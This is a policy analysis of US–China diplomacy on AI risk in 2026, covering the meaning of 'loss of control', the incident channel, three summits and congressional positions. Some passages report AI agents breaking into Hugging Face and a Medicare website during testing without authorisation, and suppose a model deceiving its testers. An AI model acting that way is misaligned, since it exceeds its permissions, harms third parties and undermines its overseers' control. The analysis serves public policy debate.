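The Chinese term for loss of control can mean more than one thing. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, according to the paper, it can mean that something no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. A chatbot that criticizes Xi against its developer's wishes would fit the first meaning, even if its owner could switch it off immediately.

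Xi's phrase "safety and controllability" is also ambiguous. Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, and officials have long used similar phrases for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. "Controllable" AI can therefore mean AI that obeys its operators, does not repeat forbidden opinions, or runs on Chinese chips.

The party's concern overlaps with the American one, as Remler granted, because a government that tolerates no independent centers of power would presumably hate to create one. This is the best argument that Beijing could come to share the American fear, even if Chen did not express it.

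But a deepfake made by an obedient AI threatens the party even though no one has lost control of the AI. Conversely, a company with loyal managers and carefully censored products could look safe to a party official while its newest model learned to deceive its testers. Neither party leadership nor control of data would stop that deception.

Some protections against losing control of AI might even weaken the party's hold on power. Outside inspectors would see inside leading Chinese companies, employees who reported problems would need protection, and the public might learn of embarrassing accidents. American officials would dislike foreign inspectors too, but a government that puts political security first has more reasons to refuse them.

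### What each reading would support

If the Chinese government fears uncontrollable AI as the signers of the Beijing statement do, it could discuss the ambitious proposals with the United States, such as limits on AI that improves itself and inspections to check that both sides comply. The 2024 framework and Xi's July speech make such talks conceivable, but they are not enough to plan on, since no official text described here offers to limit Chinese AI development.

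If Beijing mainly fears hostile use of AI, as Chen's article suggests, the two governments could still act against terrorists and criminals, who threaten both. Chinese scholars have already explored this, for example in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua collection on misuse by non-state groups. At an April 2026 meeting, scientists including Andrew Yao warned more urgently that groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

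Washington and Beijing could also promise not to impersonate each other's leaders with AI, or not to use it against hospitals and power grids. But these would be agreements between rivals about weapons, and each side would worry that the other might cheat.

Chen's fears may even make a wider agreement harder. He writes mostly about what hostile countries can do with AI they control. In the worked example, the more a country fears its rival winning, the more trust it needs before it holds back. So an American who quotes Chen as an ally against runaway AI may be citing a reason for Beijing to keep racing.

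A more cynical reading is that Beijing talks about safety mainly to end export controls and catch up. If so, Washington should offer only arrangements that are useful without concessions on chips, such as incident warnings and conversations about how each side sees the risks. Chan says China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, which fits both this reading and a sincere worry about what the leading American companies are building.

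Incident warnings make sense under any of these readings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. A government would want to know about that whether it fears runaway AI or foreign hackers. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

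The different fears would still matter once the call came. Chen's ministry expects foreign powers to attack with AI, so if Washington said that an American company's AI agents had broken into a Chinese network by accident, the ministry would want evidence. To provide it, the company might have to show its records to the Chinese government.

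## How has the Trump administration used the idea since 2026?

Until spring 2026 the Trump administration treated AI mainly as a race with China. By November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling an audience in New York that the two countries needed to guard against shared risks, while still saying that America must win. The administration has adopted the less demanding parts of the shared-threat message, such as warnings and conversation, but has agreed to nothing that would slow American companies down.

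### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Trump's team took office with little interest in AI talks with China. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. People in government and industry saw the model as a cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior official said the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it already had with China in other sensitive areas, but did not yet know how formal it would be.

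Banks were an obvious target, which may be why Treasury Secretary Bessent became the main spokesman on the subject. He said his department was helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software and would then help smaller ones, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected Google and OpenAI to make similar advances, so keeping Mythos from the public would not remove the danger for long.

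In the week of the summit, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He was describing misuse, not loss of control, and presenting misuse as a shared threat requires very little trust.

But the two governments might disagree about who should be kept away from the best American models. In April a White House memo had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, and of stripping out their safeguards in the process. It did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Some of the people Washington wants to keep out therefore work in Chinese industry, and Beijing is unlikely to put them in the same category as terrorists.

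Bessent also said that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted they would be happening if China were as far ahead. This fits poorly with the shared-threat message, because if both governments feared the same disaster, they would have a reason to talk whoever was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators held the opposite view, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both governments could therefore present the talks at home as a sign of their own strength.

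Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed at the summit to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda for the talks.

### From Hugging Face to the Washington summit

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone ordering them to attack the company. This was a different danger from the one Bessent had described, because no terrorist had got hold of the agents. American officials had already raised the idea of an emergency line in May, but the break-in gave them a much better example of an accident that might need one.

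It may also have changed what Beijing wanted to discuss. In Geneva the Chinese delegates had mainly wanted to talk about export controls. Before the September summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. He thought both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

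Bessent kept using the competition message. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported the first instance in June. At an event in September, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Less than two weeks later, he met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's visit and focused on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

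After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. It also says the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue on the same risks and benefits of "artificial intelligence", with the next round in November, and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents".

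The American and Chinese accounts differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but it continued to write "artificial intelligence".

The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could still mislead people. It sounds like a negotiation about the most extreme danger, because campaigners such as Connor Leahy want governments to forbid superintelligence. But the White House now uses the word for AI in general, including a chatbot that helps with homework, and the published texts mention only risks, benefits and incidents.

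Neither account includes a limit on what companies may build. Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the Chinese statement also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The memorandum could matter for AI too, since officers would probably be the first to hear about an accident with an armed drone.

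### How the incident channel should work

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese hospital's computers, the company would have to notice and tell the US government. A US official would then have to judge the incident serious enough and have a counterpart in Beijing to contact. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the warning and what to do.

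The governments have not said publicly how most of this would happen. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public document explained which incidents count, who staffs the channel or what either side must do after an alert.

An incident at OpenAI shows why it is hard to set the threshold for a call between Washington and Beijing. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models had entered non-public parts of a website for Australian Medicare statistics. It reported no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, the incident would clearly have met Paul Triolo's suggested trigger for a call, which is an agent getting into another country's internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan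 of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and the incident would not meet that standard.

The lower threshold would produce many more calls, each revealing an American company's failure to a rival. The higher one would protect companies from embarrassment but might leave Beijing to discover a smaller intrusion and guess at the motive. A compromise would be to report any intrusion into government or critical systems, even if it did no damage.

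Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report its companies' accidents, because staying silent may make it look guilty. It might also report that criminals had stolen a model. But it will not use the channel to announce its own attacks, so the other side will always wonder whether a reported accident is a cover story. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarized by EconoTimes, that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond.

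Bessent's description also assumes that the government responsible for the model learns of the incident first, but the Hugging Face break-in did not come to light that way. A Chinese victim might likewise notice an incident before anyone in the United States did. The channel would be more useful if the victim's government could also use it to ask questions and the other government had to answer within a fixed time.

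Triolo thinks each country would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson wants messages about incidents involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure to reach the two leaders quickly. A channel needs both technical staff to interpret server logs and leaders to give assurances that missiles will not be launched.

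Which government office houses the channel's staff will affect how long the channel lasts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that a White House official and an acting State Department envoy led the American side in Geneva, and that neither the channel nor the envoy's post survived the change of president. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose modeling the channel on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Triolo adds that the channel could work in tense periods, but only if each side protects the sensitive information it receives.

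### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official version of the message at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dinner in New York. In his prepared remarks, he said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

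He named three kinds of cooperation: exchanging their best methods for testing advanced models before release, discussing how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", and alerting each other directly to serious incidents. Agreements on all three need little checking. Neither country loses its lead by explaining how it tests a model, as long as it doesn't share the model itself, and each is safer if the other's tests are good.

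The plan to exchange methods is a change from May, when Bessent talked of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and rolling them out to the world. Under an exchange, the United States could also learn from Chinese engineers. The agents in the Hugging Face case broke out during a test, so sharing methods for isolating models during testing would address a real cause of accidents.

ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that he did not promise to slow AI development. He also did not say in the quoted passages which risks are shared, so the two governments could still have different ones in mind. EconoTimes adds that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing before release or human authority as subjects for the talks, so these were American expectations.

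Bessent qualified the message, saying that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. But he also said that they should show how to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". His position resembles Amodei's, except that Amodei would use some of the American lead to slow down for safety, while Bessent offers China only cooperation that leaves the lead intact.

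The position is consistent, but it does little about the danger that racing itself creates. Even if a company tests more carefully because of Chinese advice, it and its Chinese competitor are still racing.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

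The Chinese readout is broader and vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* both quote the passage). His statement covers all AI, not only military systems, but it does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed.

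The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *The Epoch Times* asked the White House for more detail but had received no answer when it published, according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. In Lima two years earlier, by contrast, both governments had published nearly the same sentence about nuclear weapons.

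Bessent's own wording is loose enough to matter. In one interview he gave three versions of the rule:

- People must take part in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved.

The first would rule out a ship's defensive gun that chooses and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The second might allow the gun, if shooting down a missile is not a major action. The third would allow much more, because a general who orders an invasion satisfies it even if AI then picks every target without human approval. All three versions require only that people be "involved", which is less than being in control.

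Both militaries have reasons to prefer the loosest version. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. He supports the principle but thinks that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

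Such an agreement would go beyond Lima, because it would cover conventional weapons. Bessent was in a good position to know what Trump had agreed to, and nothing in Xi's published words contradicts him. But on 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the rule would work. Neither government has written the promise down, so it would be hard for either to accuse the other of breaking it.

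### Trump's objections and the new chip rules

Trump's remarks at APEC sounded very different from Bessent's speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. He said the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle the technology.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

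These statements are compatible if "globalist" refers to rules from a world body and "guardrails" to terms the two presidents agree on themselves. Trump could then accept an incident channel and a promise about military decisions while rejecting the international regime that ControlAI wants. But he has not said what the guardrails are, and his objection to anything that would "control" AI is broad enough to cover almost any binding limit. He also seems to judge regulations by what they would cost companies, and a limit on building superintelligence would fail that test because it would be expensive by design.

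Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent defended the limits. He said the H200, an older and less capable Nvidia chip, was still the best China could buy under license, and that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own.

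In the same CNBC interview in which he announced the military agreement, he also said that Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He said competition had nothing to do with the agreement, which is probably true of a promise that requires little of either side. Competition would be harder to separate from talks about advanced models, because Beijing counts the chip controls among the dangers it faces.

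Xi still called for cooperation on AI that week, despite the new rules. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favors constraints on Chinese AI, thinks September's modest results may already be near the most the two countries can agree on. He notes that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

Administration officials do not all agree on how to treat China. Bessent spoke publicly of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, which arose after allegations of Chinese spying involving Nvidia's former chief executive. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegations groundless. In November Bessent played the differences down and said everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions".

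That dispute is about what China may buy. Separately, some American officials have doubts about enforcing any deal. Nothing agreed in 2026 has tested those doubts, because a channel, a conversation and an unwritten principle contain little to enforce. These officials could accept all three and still oppose a proposal that required inspectors.

### What both governments have confirmed

The strength of each result depends a good deal on whether both governments have put it in writing.

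| Summit | Confirmed by both governments | Claimed by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI between the governments | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors (Bessent) |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" (White House) |
| Shenzhen, November | No matching text on military AI | People involved in military decisions (Bessent); "joint guardrails" (Trump) |

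Even the confirmed results are mostly plans. In September the governments agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November, but by 17 November they had not announced a separate date for it. It is unclear whether the leaders' hour of talks in Shenzhen was meant to count as that round.

Much also depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Bessent said in New York that the relationship between the presidents now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Their relationship may help them reach agreements quickly, but the Geneva talks ended when one president left office.

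They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main issue left for that meeting is tariffs, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks they may prefer to make progress on farm goods, which is much easier than on AI and chips. They could still do something useful on AI there without settling any hard question, by publishing the same sentence about military decisions and each naming the office that will answer the incident channel.

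## How do Republicans and Democrats in office respond?

Members of Congress have voted on only a small part of the agenda behind the shared-threat message. Since 2024 they have enacted one cautious provision on AI and nuclear weapons, and many measures against Chinese technology. Most of the evidence of their views on cooperating with Beijing comes from letters, interviews and a bill announced in September 2026. Some members of both parties support talks, but nearly all the public support for common standards or a joint slowdown comes from Democrats and from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

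| Proposal | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear launches | Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Sanders sponsored a ban on AI launches | Buck sponsored it in the House | A bill that failed and a weaker provision that became law |
| Talks and warnings | 29 House Democrats in favor; Kim open; Blumenthal wary | Lankford and Daines in favor | Letters and interviews |
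| Common safety standards | 17 senators and 29 House members in favor | Lankford in favor, in general terms | Letters and one interview |
| Joint slowdown or ban | Sanders, Casar and Khanna in favor; 17 senators want Trump to consider a pause | None among the sponsors who announced Sanders's bill | An announced bill, a letter and interviews |

### Nuclear launch

In April 2023 three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, joined a Republican, Representative Ken Buck of Colorado, to introduce a bill that would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) called the bill bipartisan, though Buck was the only Republican among its lead sponsors. The Senate version, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), lists Markey, Elizabeth Warren,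 Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders.

The bill would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". According to the summary in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the ban also covered systems that select targets for nuclear weapons. Fox News reported that Markey also tried to attach the ban to the annual defense bill. Congress never enacted it.

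In December 2024, a month after Biden and Xi met in Lima, Congress enacted a milder provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position Biden and Xi had just taken.

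The provision covers more than the Lima statement because it also mentions how the weapons function and how an order is confirmed to be genuine. But it is weaker than the Markey–Lieu bill because it states a policy and does not cut off funding. It also welcomes AI in early-warning networks, despite the danger of false alarms.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". The provision calls for that but contains no penalty or spending limit to enforce it. Encode also stresses that both parties passed the measure, but they passed it as one section of an act that authorizes the whole defense program, so a vote for the act is almost no evidence of what a member thinks about AI and nuclear weapons.

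Congress has since paid more attention to AI in conventional weapons. According to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), the defense act of December 2025 gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons and set up a committee of senior defense officials to plan for artificial general intelligence. Kraus mentions no ban in the act on AI launching nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the next defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress had not finished the bill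 by October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged members to include such limits.

If Kelly's provision becomes law, it will commit the United States, but not China, to something close to what Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Human control is the easiest of the four steps for someone who distrusts China to support, because it doesn't depend on a Chinese promise. A member who votes for it may have no interest in cooperating with China.

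### Talks and warnings

When the administration announced in May 2026 that it would talk to China about AI, Semafor asked three senators for their views, which did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was "not opposed" but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did not see a path to cooperation, doubted that China was trustworthy, and thought a channel would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

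Lankford came closest to the shared-threat message. He said the Chinese would face threats to their culture "just the same as we would", and he spoke of an international agreement on "parameters", which is more than a hotline, but didn't say what the parameters should be. He was endorsing a plan that a Republican administration had already announced, so his answer doesn't show whether he would have supported the same talks under Biden.

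Blumenthal's objection holds for some kinds of talks. If engineers from both countries compared the inner workings of their models, Chinese participants could learn something valuable. A call to report that an American company's AI agents have escaped would carry much less of that risk, although it might reveal which company's safeguards failed.

House Democrats made a more detailed request on 18 September, a week before Xi's visit to Washington. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) describes a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent. Its 29 signers, all Democrats, asked for a standing crisis channel, contact between American and Chinese researchers, and action to stop advanced AI from spreading to third parties. They wrote that the two nations disagree about much but "are also vulnerable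 to the same AI risks". Their examples were both of misuse: an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But the letter also cites AI researchers' warnings that the technology could endanger humanity.

Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel the following week. The letter probably had little influence on that, since American officials had been considering such a channel since May, but the agreement shows that Democrats were asking a Republican administration for something it already wanted.

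Reactions to the September summit as a whole were more visibly partisan. Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively and called the relationship "too big to fail", according to *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* by the Indian news agency IANS. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", but he was complaining about farm exports and rare-earth minerals, which doesn't show that he opposes AI talks.

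Members also combined talks with pressure around the same summit. Lankford signed a letter with senators of both parties asking Trump to press Xi to release imprisoned pastors and members of religious minorities. Merkley, who had cosponsored the nuclear bill, criticized Republicans for blocking his resolution against Chinese harassment of critics abroad. Advocates say a politician can work with Beijing on AI while opposing it on other matters, and senators already mix cooperation and opposition in other parts of the relationship.

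### The House China committee

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Ro Khanna of California is its senior Democrat. Both sharply criticize Beijing, but they want very different things from it on AI.

Moolenaar discussed Trump's trip to Asia on television shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. In excerpts the House Select Committee on China published as *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that reducing nuclear risk is "in everyone's interest" and that such conversations are worth having. He expected no agreements, because China has resisted joining them. These remarks presented nuclear weapons as a shared threat. On AI, he talked about keeping advanced chips from China and writing the administration's export controls into law, so that a later president could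 not easily drop them.

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, Moolenaar and another committee chairman published an investigation titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The title presents Chinese AI as something American companies need protection from. Two days before publication, the committee had quoted Moolenaar saying that Congress must not "let up on the gas pedal" on chip controls. The timing of the investigation may be a coincidence, and its title does not rule out talks with China.

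Khanna responds to the rivalry with China by asking for a treaty. In letters to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, quoted in IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, he wrote that "neither the US nor China wins" if people lose control of the technology. He evidently thinks China is worth bargaining with even though the same letters accuse the companies of complicity in human rights abuses, of helping China's military and of illicitly distilling American models.

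He had earlier asked the three companies to join American ones in promising to slow down, and they did not reply by his deadline of 22 September. He told them that every refusal strengthens the case for a binding treaty between governments. Their silence does show that a voluntary slowdown including China is unlikely. But the Chinese companies may have been silent because their government also dislikes the idea, in which case a treaty would face the same problem.

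Khanna has asked for American intelligence agencies to assess how well Xi and the Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks, including misalignment. He told NBC that a self-improving AI is a bigger danger to China than to the United States because China is a more closed society, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. That may be true, but Beijing would also have to believe it, so the assessment would help his case more than another letter.

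### Common safety standards

On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, and the signers included Warren, Maria Cantwell and Tammy Duckworth. They want the agreement to cover testing, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they cited American and Soviet arms control as a precedent because those rivals found ways to check each other's compliance.

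The senators noted that China reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI, but they were unsure how consistently it applies the rules. They also wanted Congress to continue with domestic safeguards while the governments talked, so that slow diplomacy would not become an excuse for doing nothing.

The seventeen signers are well under half of the Senate's Democrats, and no Republican signed. But the signatures don't show how either party would vote. Democrats who didn't sign may have no objection, and Republicans who want to influence a Republican president have better ways than signing a letter led by a Democrat. Still, signing the letter is a more definite commitment than Lankford's remark about parameters, because the signers named the subjects of an agreement and asked for ways to enforce it.

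"Common standards" can also mean different things to members of the same party. The Van Hollen letter concentrates on cyberattacks, biological weapons and military systems. Kristen McDonald Rivet, a Michigan Democrat, asked Trump and Xi the same day for common rules to protect workers and consumers as well as security. The United States and China might agree on how to test whether a model can design a virus but have little to discuss about jobs.

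Democrats have pushed for chip controls as well as standards. While his colleagues were writing to Trump about safety, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The positions are compatible because, as Amodei argues, a bigger US lead leaves more time for safety. But Chinese officials who list export controls among the dangers of AI would receive both messages from the same party in the same week.

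Congress has acted more on competition with China than on the danger AI poses to both countries. At a June 2026 hearing, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. According to Kraus, the December 2025 defense act effectively bars DeepSeek's products from the Defense Department and from intelligence agencies' national security systems, and it restricts American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors. The proposals for common standards so far exist only in letters.

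### A slowdown or a ban

Members of Congress have proposed at least three kinds of restraint, with different roles for China. The Van Hollen letter asks Trump to consider a mutual pause with China in developing advanced AI. Khanna wants an enforceable treaty against AI that improves itself without human training, with monitoring of leading laboratories. Sanders would start with restraint in the United States, regardless of what China does.

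Sanders had moved toward this position in the spring, after he brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol. On 11 May, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he welcomed plans for Trump and Xi to discuss AI and asked them for progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

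The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Sen. Bernie Sanders' office described the legislation as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, so the announcement and a one-page summary show what the sponsors want but may not match the bill's final wording.

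Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people would call a system that only matches human performance AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI. The ban might therefore apply to a product that companies already sell, even though it sounds as if it applies to future systems.

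The bill's one clause on other countries would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Neither the ban nor the pause depends on other countries agreeing. The clause offers China nothing in return, and it includes the export controls that Beijing most resents.

This makes it easy to object that the bill would help China. In the earlier worked example, a country that holds back while its rival races does worse than if it had raced too, but the difference is much smaller when the danger is high. Sanders could reply that by stopping first, the United States would give Beijing the evidence of good faith that an assurance game requires. That might work if Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, but if they mainly fear American power, they would have a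 reason to use the pause to catch up.

Khanna supports the Sanders–Casar bill, but his own treaty proposal answers this objection better because it would bind both countries and include verification. The proposal is also narrower because it would ban self-improving AI, which he defines as AI that can train itself without people. He says nobody can build it yet. Like the limit that Hinton, Yao and others proposed in Beijing, this ban might not cover a company whose engineers still supervised the process.

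Khanna does not expect a treaty soon, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, a Romanian account of his interview with The Verge. As a first step, he wants American and Chinese technologists to work out safeguards and ways to check compliance. He considered September's agreement to keep talking constructive but far from enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings also says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that any arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

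Trump is the most important opponent of a slowdown. In September he repeatedly rejected the idea because he feared that regulation would give up ground to China, the Los Angeles Times reports. After the summit, Daines said that the United States must "continue to lead" in an AI race it cannot take lightly. He had just praised the talks with Xi and wasn't discussing the Sanders bill. His position is probably comfortable for a Republican senator because it supports the president's diplomacy and requires no concessions from American companies.

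### Accusations of helping China

Advocates of cooperation with China risk being accused of working for it. Trump has come close to making this accusation against people who oppose data centers. The Los Angeles Times reports that he accused China of fueling American opposition to them. In a September post, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

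Accusing China of secretly organizing or paying for the opposition to data centers is different from saying that the opposition pleases China. Investigators could check the first claim by looking for money or fake accounts. If only the second is true, the opponents may be sincere, and the question is whether they are right. In his post, Trump says that China is happy and that there is a conspiracy, but he offers no evidence that Beijing is behind it. Many people also object to data centers for reasons unrelated to China or superintelligence, such as the cost of electricity.

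Sanders is an obvious target for both kinds of accusation. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have proposed a bill that would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law. But the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would displease the Chinese government because it wants more American chips.

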